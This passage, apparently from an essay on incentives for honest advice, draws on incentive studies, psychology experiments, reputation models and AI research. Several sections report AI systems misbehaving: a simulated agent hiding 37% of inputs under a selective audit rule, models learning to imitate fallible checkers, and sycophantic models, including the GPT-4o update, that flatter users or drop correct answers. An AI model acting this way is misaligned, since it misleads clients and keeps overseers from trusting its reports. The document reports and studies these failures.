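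In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone can't be used to tell which one. Rewarding agreement with the majority would have penalized the best model for many of its correct answers.

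AI models' errors are also correlated when they forecast or grade. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine model judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

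Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims will get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, but halving the error rates instead lowers it to 2.0%. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. A client seeking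 a second opinion should probably care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the correct answers. A tester asks each model, separately, whether the tenant may leave in year three and whether the tenant may not. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The test misses errors that both models make consistently, accepting a false claim and rejecting its opposite.

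Peer scoring therefore seems better at exposing a model that misreports its beliefs than at correcting beliefs that many models share.

### Keeping a report out of its own grade

Clients often want a written recommendation, which someone has to judge. Suppose the shop owner gives three advisors' reports to an AI system, which picks a plan and later decides whose advice deserved payment. A persuasive report could then influence its own grade. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes separating the choice of plan from the grading. Every report may influence the choice, but the label used to grade an advisor must come from a process that the advisor's own report cannot directly influence.

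The proposal first turns each report into a fixed record of its claims, forecasts and evidence, so that persuasive wording adds nothing. The decision can draw on all the records, but each advisor's label comes from other evidence, chosen by a rule set in advance. That evidence might be an independent audit of fees and risk a year later for a retirement plan, or the opinion of a second lawyer who has not seen the first opinion for a contract.

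Real procedures are seldom so clean, so Della Penna calculates how much contamination an honest advisor's incentive can survive. Honesty remains the best strategy if

*m* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

Here *m* is how much more the advisor earns by reporting honestly than by telling any lie when the label is clean, and *D* is the most the advisor could gain outside the payment by influencing the decision. *L* is how much the payment for a given report can vary with the label, and *ε* is the contamination, the most the label's probabilities can differ from the clean label's.

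In the two-lawyer example, the lawyer earns $6.25 more by being honest, and the payment for a report of "sound" can vary by $70. If the lawyer has no outside interest, the guarantee holds for contamination below 6.25/140, or about 4.5 percentage points. A reviewer who had skimmed the first lawyer's opinion could easily be swayed by more than that. Raising all the payments tenfold would help against a commission, but not against a contaminated label, because the reward for manipulating the label would also rise tenfold. The owner could instead use a clean label in some cases, chosen at random. If contamination were 10 percentage points, the owner would have to do this in more than 55% of cases.

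The proposal also explains why advisors in a large group shouldn't all be paid according to the group's conclusion. If 21 advisors each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, one false report will rarely change the majority, so each advisor gains at most 0.2% of the prize on average by being honest. Paying each advisor for matching the majority of the other 20 raises that gain to about 60% of the prize, provided that their errors are independent.

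Della Penna's results are theoretical, and he warns that a clean label can still be wrong. Leaving out an advisor's own report achieves little if the same party controls the other reports, and responses to separate prompts from one model may share that model's biases. Both problems arise when an AI system grades advice from a copy of itself.

### Scoring the stated reasons

A client who cannot check a recommendation may still want to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Software can test this on a model by changing one input at a time and running the model again. The same test would not work on a human broker, who would remember the previous inputs.

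In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate from 0 to 1 how much each input mattered. For example, a planning assistant might rate the length of the lease at 0.5. The software then substitutes other lease lengths and measures the share of substitutions that change the recommendation. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that share.

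Since each test takes several runs, a developer may test only some inputs. Testing only the inputs that the model rates as important rewards it for hiding an input's influence. Suppose changing the length of the lease changes the recommendation half the time, and the test tries three other lengths. The measured share of changed recommendations can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an accurate rating of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.083, while a rating of 0 avoids the penalty because the input is never tested.

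In a simulation, an agent that maximized its expected score hid 37% of the inputs under this rule. When the researchers reserved 10% of the tests for inputs chosen regardless of the ratings, the agent reported about 98% of inputs truthfully. When they instead gave it a bonus for each input it reported, it exaggerated irrelevant ones. Five commercial models almost always followed the same incentives when the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, but did so much less often when they had to work out the rewards themselves.

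This method checks whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour, not whether they are good. A mismatch can still matter a great deal to a client. For example, in questions about people, the models often understated the influence of identity, such as race or gender. Changing one input at a time can also miss causes that overlap. If either of two warning signs would be enough to make the assistant advise against expanding, removing either one alone leaves the advice unchanged, so both appear irrelevant.

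### What training on behaviour cannot guarantee

All the training rewards discussed so far depend on a model's outputs, and developers hope that the resulting habits persist once the scoring stops. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training with such rewards cannot guarantee honesty. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model believes most likely.

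Suppose a developer trains the planning assistant on simple leases, and a lawyer grades every answer accurately. The assistant might learn to report what the lease means or what the lawyer would conclude. Both habits produce the same answers throughout training, so rewards for answers cannot favour either one. The answers differ only later, for example on a 300-page loan agreement with a trap that the lawyer would miss.

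The theorem applies when the checker makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour any of the models that perform equally well. Training may then produce a model that imitates the checker. If the checker makes predictable mistakes during training, the result is stronger, because every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions must imitate the checker. Replacing the lawyer with other AI models doesn't avoid the problem, since their judgements are also fallible.

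The theorem does not establish how likely imitation is. A real training method may favour one habit over the other, perhaps because reading the lease is simpler than predicting the lawyer's answer. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty when the checker knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on the linesmen and earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. His best strategy is to make the call he believes is most likely to be right, even though he will sometimes be wrong. The incentive can remain even if the checker makes random mistakes that the advisor cannot predict. If a model is capable enough and has enough information to settle a question, its honest answer is also the true one.

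Training a model on old cases whose outcomes are now known, such as leases that courts later interpreted, can reduce the risk that it learns to imitate the people who check its advice. The model must not have already seen the rulings. A ruling can reveal a problem that a lawyer checking the lease would have missed, and a model that had learned to imitate the lawyer would miss it too and lose reward.

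## How people judge advice, and how advisors behave when they must answer for it

Honest, well-calibrated advice helps only clients who give it the right weight, and an advisor loses no business over careless advice if clients do not notice it. For decades, psychologists have studied how people react to advice, mostly with short estimation tasks.

### How far advice moves people

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, with their own first estimate and another student's, and gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

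The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a student first guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the advisor says 1830. If the student settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the advice, and 1 would mean adopting it completely. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight was 0.48, which would have brought her to the correct year.

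The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27, although the advisors were about as accurate as the people they advised. Yaniv calculated from the correct dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44. The average weight across 129 samples from similar experiments is about 0.39. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to underweight advice egocentric discounting, and Bonaccio and Dalal, in a 2006 review, treat it as one of the field's most reliable findings.

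Advice still helps a lot when people discount it. It reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45, because two people's mistakes partly cancel out. If the students had given every piece of advice 0.17 more weight, the average shortfall, their error would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%.

Yaniv argues that people favor their own opinion because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the advisor's. Students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons of their own, gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the others gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their first estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. A shop owner who feels sure about expanding would be influenced least by the broker who strongly disagrees, even though that broker's warning might be the most useful.

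People may have some reason to discount advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that they bring to the laboratory habits from everyday life, where trusting too much can do serious harm.

People give more weight to advice when they are told the advisor is good. The average weight is 0.48 for advisors whom experimenters describe as good, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those described as poor. The last two figures are too close to distinguish reliably, so an unknown advisor's advice gets about as little weight as a bad one's. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

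### Why confidence persuades

Clients who know nothing about an advisor's record often judge by how sure the advisor sounds. This is reasonable when confident people tend to be right, but confidence is often only weakly related to accuracy. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) invented advisors whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

In their second experiment, 377 people guessed the weights of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. An advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range. Each advisor was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five and, independently of that, expressed either about 95% or about 30% confidence. One group of participants learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, and a second group never found out. A third could find out by giving up one lottery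 ticket, when participants could earn at most two per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to unconfident advisors | Did accuracy affect the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes: 0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | No clear effect overall |

With free feedback, accuracy determined how persuasive an advisor was, and the effect of confidence was small enough to be chance. Participants also penalized unjustified confidence, rating advisors who were always wrong 2.4 out of 5 for credibility if they were confident and 3.0 if they were hesitant. Without feedback, they couldn't tell the two kinds of advisor apart and followed the confident ones.

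The results for paid feedback are the most worrying. Only 35% of people with a confident advisor ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Declining to pay may have been sensible at that price, but it meant overconfident advisors were the least likely to be caught. People who never paid gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42, while confidence made no difference to the weight among those who did pay.

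Chatbot users are usually like the second or third group, with no feedback or only feedback that takes time or money to get. Published error rates would bring them closer to the first group. Without those rates, a developer gains little by training a model to express uncertainty, since a version that always states 95% confidence would persuade more people.

### What disclosing a conflict of interest does

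Regulators often require advisors to disclose conflicts of interest, expecting clients to discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Students acting as advisors examined each jar closely and suggested a value to other students, who saw the jar only briefly from a distance. The second group earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value, which averaged $18.16.

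When advisors also earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested $16.48 on average. When they earned more for high estimates and the estimators did not know it, they suggested $20.16. When a note in large type told the estimators about the conflict, the advisors suggested $24.16. All the advisors also wrote down their private estimates. With disclosure, their advice exceeded those estimates by more than $7, about twice as much as without disclosure.

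Estimators who read about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little. They took about $4 more off the suggested values than estimators with unconflicted advisors did, but the values suggested to them were almost $8 higher. Disclosure therefore reduced the estimators' earnings and raised the advisors'.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. Many advisors did this, although a smaller group became more restrained for fear of looking obviously biased. The second is moral licensing, in which advisors feel free to mislead clients who have been warned. Participants judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. Disclosure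 also cost estimators money in a more realistic task, where they guessed the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes experiments in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisors would win a prize only if the client chose the other. When these advisors recommended the worse die, 52% of clients took it if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the advisor disclosed the conflict. Clients who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it, since that would imply that the advisor was corrupt. They were less likely to give in if they could decide in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the advisor.

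Other researchers have had better results with disclosure, and Cain and Banker discuss three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). In Koch and Schmidt's experiments, disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisors could build a reputation. In Church and Kuang's, it reduced bias when clients could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped where professional norms put the client first.

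Cain, who also worked on the coin-jar experiment, and Banker object that these studies made lying too easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's design, for example, advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, in which case there is no lie for feedback to expose. The objection weakens the favourable studies as evidence about medicine, but it also suggests that disclosure could work where someone can check the advice against a known answer.

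Disclosure might also work better for AI advisors if clients can choose between them. Clients had that choice in Erlei's market, where showing them the models' objectives helped. The estimators in the coin-jar study could not choose their advisor, so they could only try to correct for the bias. A client alone at a screen may also feel less awkward refusing advice than one facing a broker. But if an accounting-software firm earns commission on the loans its assistant recommends, disclosing the commission could still make the firm's managers feel entitled to push those loans harder.

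### Answering for the method or for the result

Professional advisors may have to justify how they reached their advice (process accountability) or may be judged only on whether it proved right (outcome accountability). *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on when having to answer to others improves judgement and when it makes it worse. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. People who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities, and were less inclined to persist with a failing plan because of what they had already spent. Outcome accountability adds stress without showing people how to reach the right answer.

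The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) challenge the idea that it is always better. Patil and colleagues report that, in the 2011 experiments, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to judge a case as a whole.

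Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory version resembles working life. Participants usually did not know what their evaluators would count as good reasoning, so they had to think carefully about every possible objection. An employee who knows the firm's approved procedure can follow it even when it is wrong for the case.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches over ten months. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to answer for their method, their results, both or neither. Forecasters gave probabilities for 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could revise each forecast until the question closed. The process group had to apply guidelines for good forecasting, such as checking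 how often similar events had happened before. The outcome group had the same training but answered only for accuracy.

Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those judged on results were more accurate than those judged on method, and their lead grew over time. However, explanations from forecasters judged on method were more useful to other forecasters, whose accuracy improved after reading them. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on method, and they shared knowledge better than those judged only on results.

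These results came from questions that resolved within months, so the outcome group, unlike a pension adviser, could learn from its mistakes. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not help on politically charged tasks or those dominated by chance, and sometimes made performance worse.

A developer training a model must similarly choose whether to reward correct answers or sound reasoning. Stress is not a factor in that choice, but conformity might be, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to write whatever the graders approve of. Written reasoning would still help an accountant review the model's advice, as long as the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

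### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Early experiments on computer advice seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. When they guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people.

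The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. People may start with a favourable view of computers but forgive a computer's errors less readily than a person's.

Language models complicate this because they give explanations as well as numbers, and the explanations persuade people. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from models from 2024 or earlier and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

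How an AI words its uncertainty affects how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The calibration training described earlier could therefore benefit clients if the deployer lets the model express its uncertainty to them in plain words. Experimenters have done much less work on what happens when users learn who would pay for a mistake.

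Without such cues, people are poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to judge answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and others by a language model that is now several generations old. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart, and they trusted AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as much as they trusted the doctors' answers. Ratings like these would be a poor reward for training a medical advisor.

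Claims that people trust AI too much or too little should be read with caution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. Of these, 39 concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

A trial from Oxford avoids much of this difficulty by comparing how well people do with and without a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while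 a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms. The models also typically suggested several conditions, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

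The models in the trial were more than two years old by December 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer answers. A developer whose stake depends on how its model scores when tested alone has little reason to check whether they do. Tying the stake to what clients decide after talking to the model would give the developer a reason to check.

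## Reputation as a stake in future business

Most human advisors have a stake in their advice even without a payment formula or a lawsuit, because a dissatisfied client can take the next job elsewhere. The size of that stake depends on how much the next job is worth and whether the client learns that the advice was bad.

### When repeat business keeps an advisor honest

Suppose a loan broker earns a profit of *v* each year from a shop owner's custom. By recommending an unsuitable loan, the broker could make a one-time gain of *g*. The owner finds out with probability *q* and then never comes back. The discount factor *δ* is the value that the broker places on a dollar of next year's profit, compared with a dollar now. It is below 1 because the broker may be impatient or may expect the owner to retire. The future business is worth *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1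 − *δ*). Honesty therefore pays if

*g* ≤ *qδv*/(1 − *δ*).

With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the limit is 9 if the owner always detects bad advice, so the broker would turn down a gain of up to nine years' profit. If the owner detects bad advice only one time in ten, the limit falls to 0.9, and a commission worth one year's profit is enough to make the broker give bad advice.

A delay in finding out also weakens the stake. If the owner is certain to find out, but ten years later than before, the limit falls from 9 to about 3.1. With a thirty-year delay, as with a retirement plan, it falls to about 0.4.

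Clients also often see only whether a plan failed, so they can misjudge whether the advice was to blame. Suppose the owner leaves after any failure, and plans fail 60% of the time after bad advice and 30% of the time after good advice. The limit is then only about 0.7. Bad advice often goes unpunished, and an honest broker has less future business to protect because bad luck drives clients away.

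### How concern for reputation distorts advice

Clients also use an advisor's past behaviour to judge how honest and skilled the advisor is. Advisors who know this may change their advice to influence that judgement.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a client who is unsure of an advisor's motives. The advisor becomes credible by consistently giving accurate information, and in some situations then gains by using that credibility to deceive the client. Suppose a broker would give dishonest advice only for a gain above 9. The broker would advise honestly on small loans that offer a dishonest gain of 1 or 2, but not on a large one that offers 12. From years of good advice on small loans, the client would learn little about how the broker would advise on the large one. A reputation for skill can have a similar effect. In *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016), the client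 dismisses advisors who seem incompetent, and an advisor whose reputation for competence improves is more tempted to push their own agenda.

Concern for reputation can also keep an honest advisor from saying what they think. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an advisor who wants exactly what the client wants, but whom the client suspects of bias. Suppose half of all brokers secretly take money from a lender and always say "borrow". The other half are honest, and 80% of their predictions about whether an expansion will succeed are correct. Half of all expansions succeed. When a broker says "borrow" and the expansion succeeds, the chance that the broker is honest falls from 50% to 44%, because dishonest brokers say "borrow" more often. If the expansion fails, it falls to 17%. If the broker says "don't borrow", it rises to 100%, because only honest brokers say that.

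An honest broker who expects to advise the owner again therefore has a reason to say "don't borrow" even when the prospects look good. She may want a good name only so that the owner listens to her later. In Morris's model, if later decisions matter enough to her, her advice conveys nothing. Concern for reputation also leads biased advisors to moderate their advice and lets clients learn something about who is biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of information. In *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2014) describe the reverse case, in which unbiased experts deliberately take provocative positions for the sake of their reputation.

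Advisors who want to seem accurate have a different reason to misreport. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose client later compares the report with what happened. In their simplest case, the expert sees either a good or a bad sign. Suppose a typical broker's reading of the books is right 70% of the time. Honest reporting is then possible only if the chance of success was between 30% and 70% before anyone read the books.

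In a trade where 80% of expansions succeed, a broker who sees a bad sign still puts the chance of success at 63%. She predicts success because that is more likely to make her look right. The owner who pledged the family home, and needs a chance above 75%, never hears the warning. Experts with finer-grained information can almost never report all of it honestly. In the paper's main examples, they shade their reports towards what the client already expects, because an extreme prediction suggests poor information. A strictly proper scoring rule would remove this incentive, but clients judging a broker's talent do not apply a fixed formula.

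The same reasoning can lead a second advisor to repeat the first one's opinion. Suppose 60% of expansions succeed and the first broker honestly reports a good sign, which raises the chance of success to 78%. A second broker who knows this and sees a bad sign puts the chance back at 60%. She still looks better by predicting success, so she agrees with the first broker, and the owner pays for a second opinion without learning about the bad sign. Not showing the second broker the first broker's report avoids the problem.

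Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, introduced this explanation for why managers copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. They thought such herding required good managers to make similar errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, showed that herding generally happens even when the managers' information is independent.

### What advanced stock analysts' careers

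Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, so researchers can compare the accuracy of the forecasts with the analysts' later careers. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (1998), Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus than older ones. Herding models predict this if younger analysts have more to lose. In later work, the same researchers found that inaccurate or bold forecasts were more likely to end a young analyst's career than an older one's.

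Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They counted a move to a more prestigious house as a success. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 2% of analysts at less prestigious houses moved up each year.

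Hong and Kubik suggest that the houses valued optimistic analysts because they helped sell shares and win investment-banking business. Consistent with this, accuracy did less to protect analysts from a move down when they covered companies whose shares their own house had brought to market. The same was true during the stock boom of 1996 to 2000.

An analyst's accuracy may depend partly on pleasing company managers. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival*, studied analysts who began with optimistic forecasts and turned pessimistic just before a company announced its earnings, a pattern that managers like. These analysts made more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs. The study covers years before an American rule restricted what managers could tell favoured analysts in private.

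An analyst's career depended on investors who wanted accuracy and on an employer that also profited from optimism. Career concerns improve advice only to the extent that the people who control the advisor's future business know and care whether the advice was right.

### Who has a reputation when the advisor is a model

A language model has no future business to lose, and few versions last long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had to change the model that rated their data partway through the study because the developer had retired the first one.

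The brands of the developer and of a deployer, such as the accounting-software firm that sells the planning assistant, last longer. The condition for honesty therefore applies to these companies. A brand can be a better safeguard than one broker's reputation because a model repeats its faults. If a model gives the same bad advice to 1,000 shop owners, and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing, at least one will almost certainly notice and can warn the others.

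However, the developer may lose little business from the warning. People use the same chatbot for emails, homework and programming, and few would give it up because a stranger took out a bad loan on its advice. If a scandal costs the developer 2% of its future business, the limit on the gain from bad advice falls from 9 to 0.18, even when detection is certain.

Complaints are also a poor measure of how often clients notice bad advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree. In about 9.5% of the discussions, users expressed serious concerns, and in 1.3% they said the flattery had made the chatbot hard to trust. Such a count would miss people who followed flattering advice without recognizing the flattery.

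### Approval as a substitute for quality

Developers seldom learn whether advice was good, but they can easily learn whether users liked it. They collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, ask users to choose between two answers, and track how much people use the product. A developer that optimizes for these measures may end up with a *sycophantic* model, which agrees with users and flatters them when it should correct them.

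On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

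Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests, which didn't measure sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI went with the users' view and released the model. By Sunday 27 April it had recognized the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

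Concern for the brand may well have hastened the reversal, but this fault was unusually easy to see. Any user could notice the gushing tone, whereas a model that misreads break clauses in leases could sound normal for years. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps if users eventually discover which advice was bad, but satisfied clients who never find out will still reward the wrong answer.

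Later measurements suggest that the problem is widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Given accounts of disputes in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

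Models also sometimes abandon correct answers to factual questions when the user disagrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which this happened in 14.7% of cases.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% if told to agree. In separate studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the one with no special instructions. The quality of their finished emails did not differ detectably between versions. These users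 had little chance to see the accuracy advantage, since the policy questions had no agreed answers. They may have been reacting to a blunter manner.

However, users do not seem to want unlimited flattery. In Naveed and Fain's studies, the versions told to be agreeable got no better ratings than the uninstructed one. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. A more sycophantic chatbot scored slightly lower for usefulness than an ordinary one, and people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. All 102 other models the researchers tested raised more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this slant had not grown since 2024.

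These results fit a market that has settled near the amount of agreement users like. Users rate a model lower if it agrees less than they are used to, and gain nothing from one that agrees more. Advice at that level can still be useful: in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ordinary chatbots brought people with opposite leanings closer together and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. But the slant had not shrunk since 2024, despite the publicity around GPT-4o.

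Raters differ in how strongly they prefer answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyses three sets of human choices between answers. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among paid workers, 8.6 among voters on a public website, and 1.5 among annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the website's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the international annotators slightly favoured disagreement. A developer could therefore reduce the pull towards flattery by choosing its raters carefully.

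A long relationship with a client may make an AI advisor's advice worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A human broker who has known a client for years has more business to lose by misleading them. An assistant that stores the same history gains no such stake, but has more information about what the client would like to hear.

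### Identities and ratings for AI agents

A rating helps future clients only if it stays attached to the advisor who earned it. This is difficult for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a client, because anyone can start one under a new name. Some developers have proposed public registries. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, defines one registry that gives each agent a lasting identifier and another where clients post feedback.

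Reputation does less to keep an operator honest when new identities are cheap. Suppose an operator can replace a disgraced agent with a new one for a hundredth of a year's profit, and clients treat newcomers like everyone else. Exposure then costs the operator only the price of the new identity. Even if clients detect all bad advice, the largest dishonest gain that reputation can deter falls from 9 years' profit to about a hundredth of a year's profit.

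Clients can respond by distrusting newcomers. If a new agent earned nothing for its first three years, starting again would cost the operator those years' profits, and the limit would rise to about 2.4. But honest newcomers would lose the same profits, and few models stay in use for three years. Operators could also register hundreds of agents in advance and let them age. And if owners can sell their identifiers, a dishonest operator can buy one with a good record.

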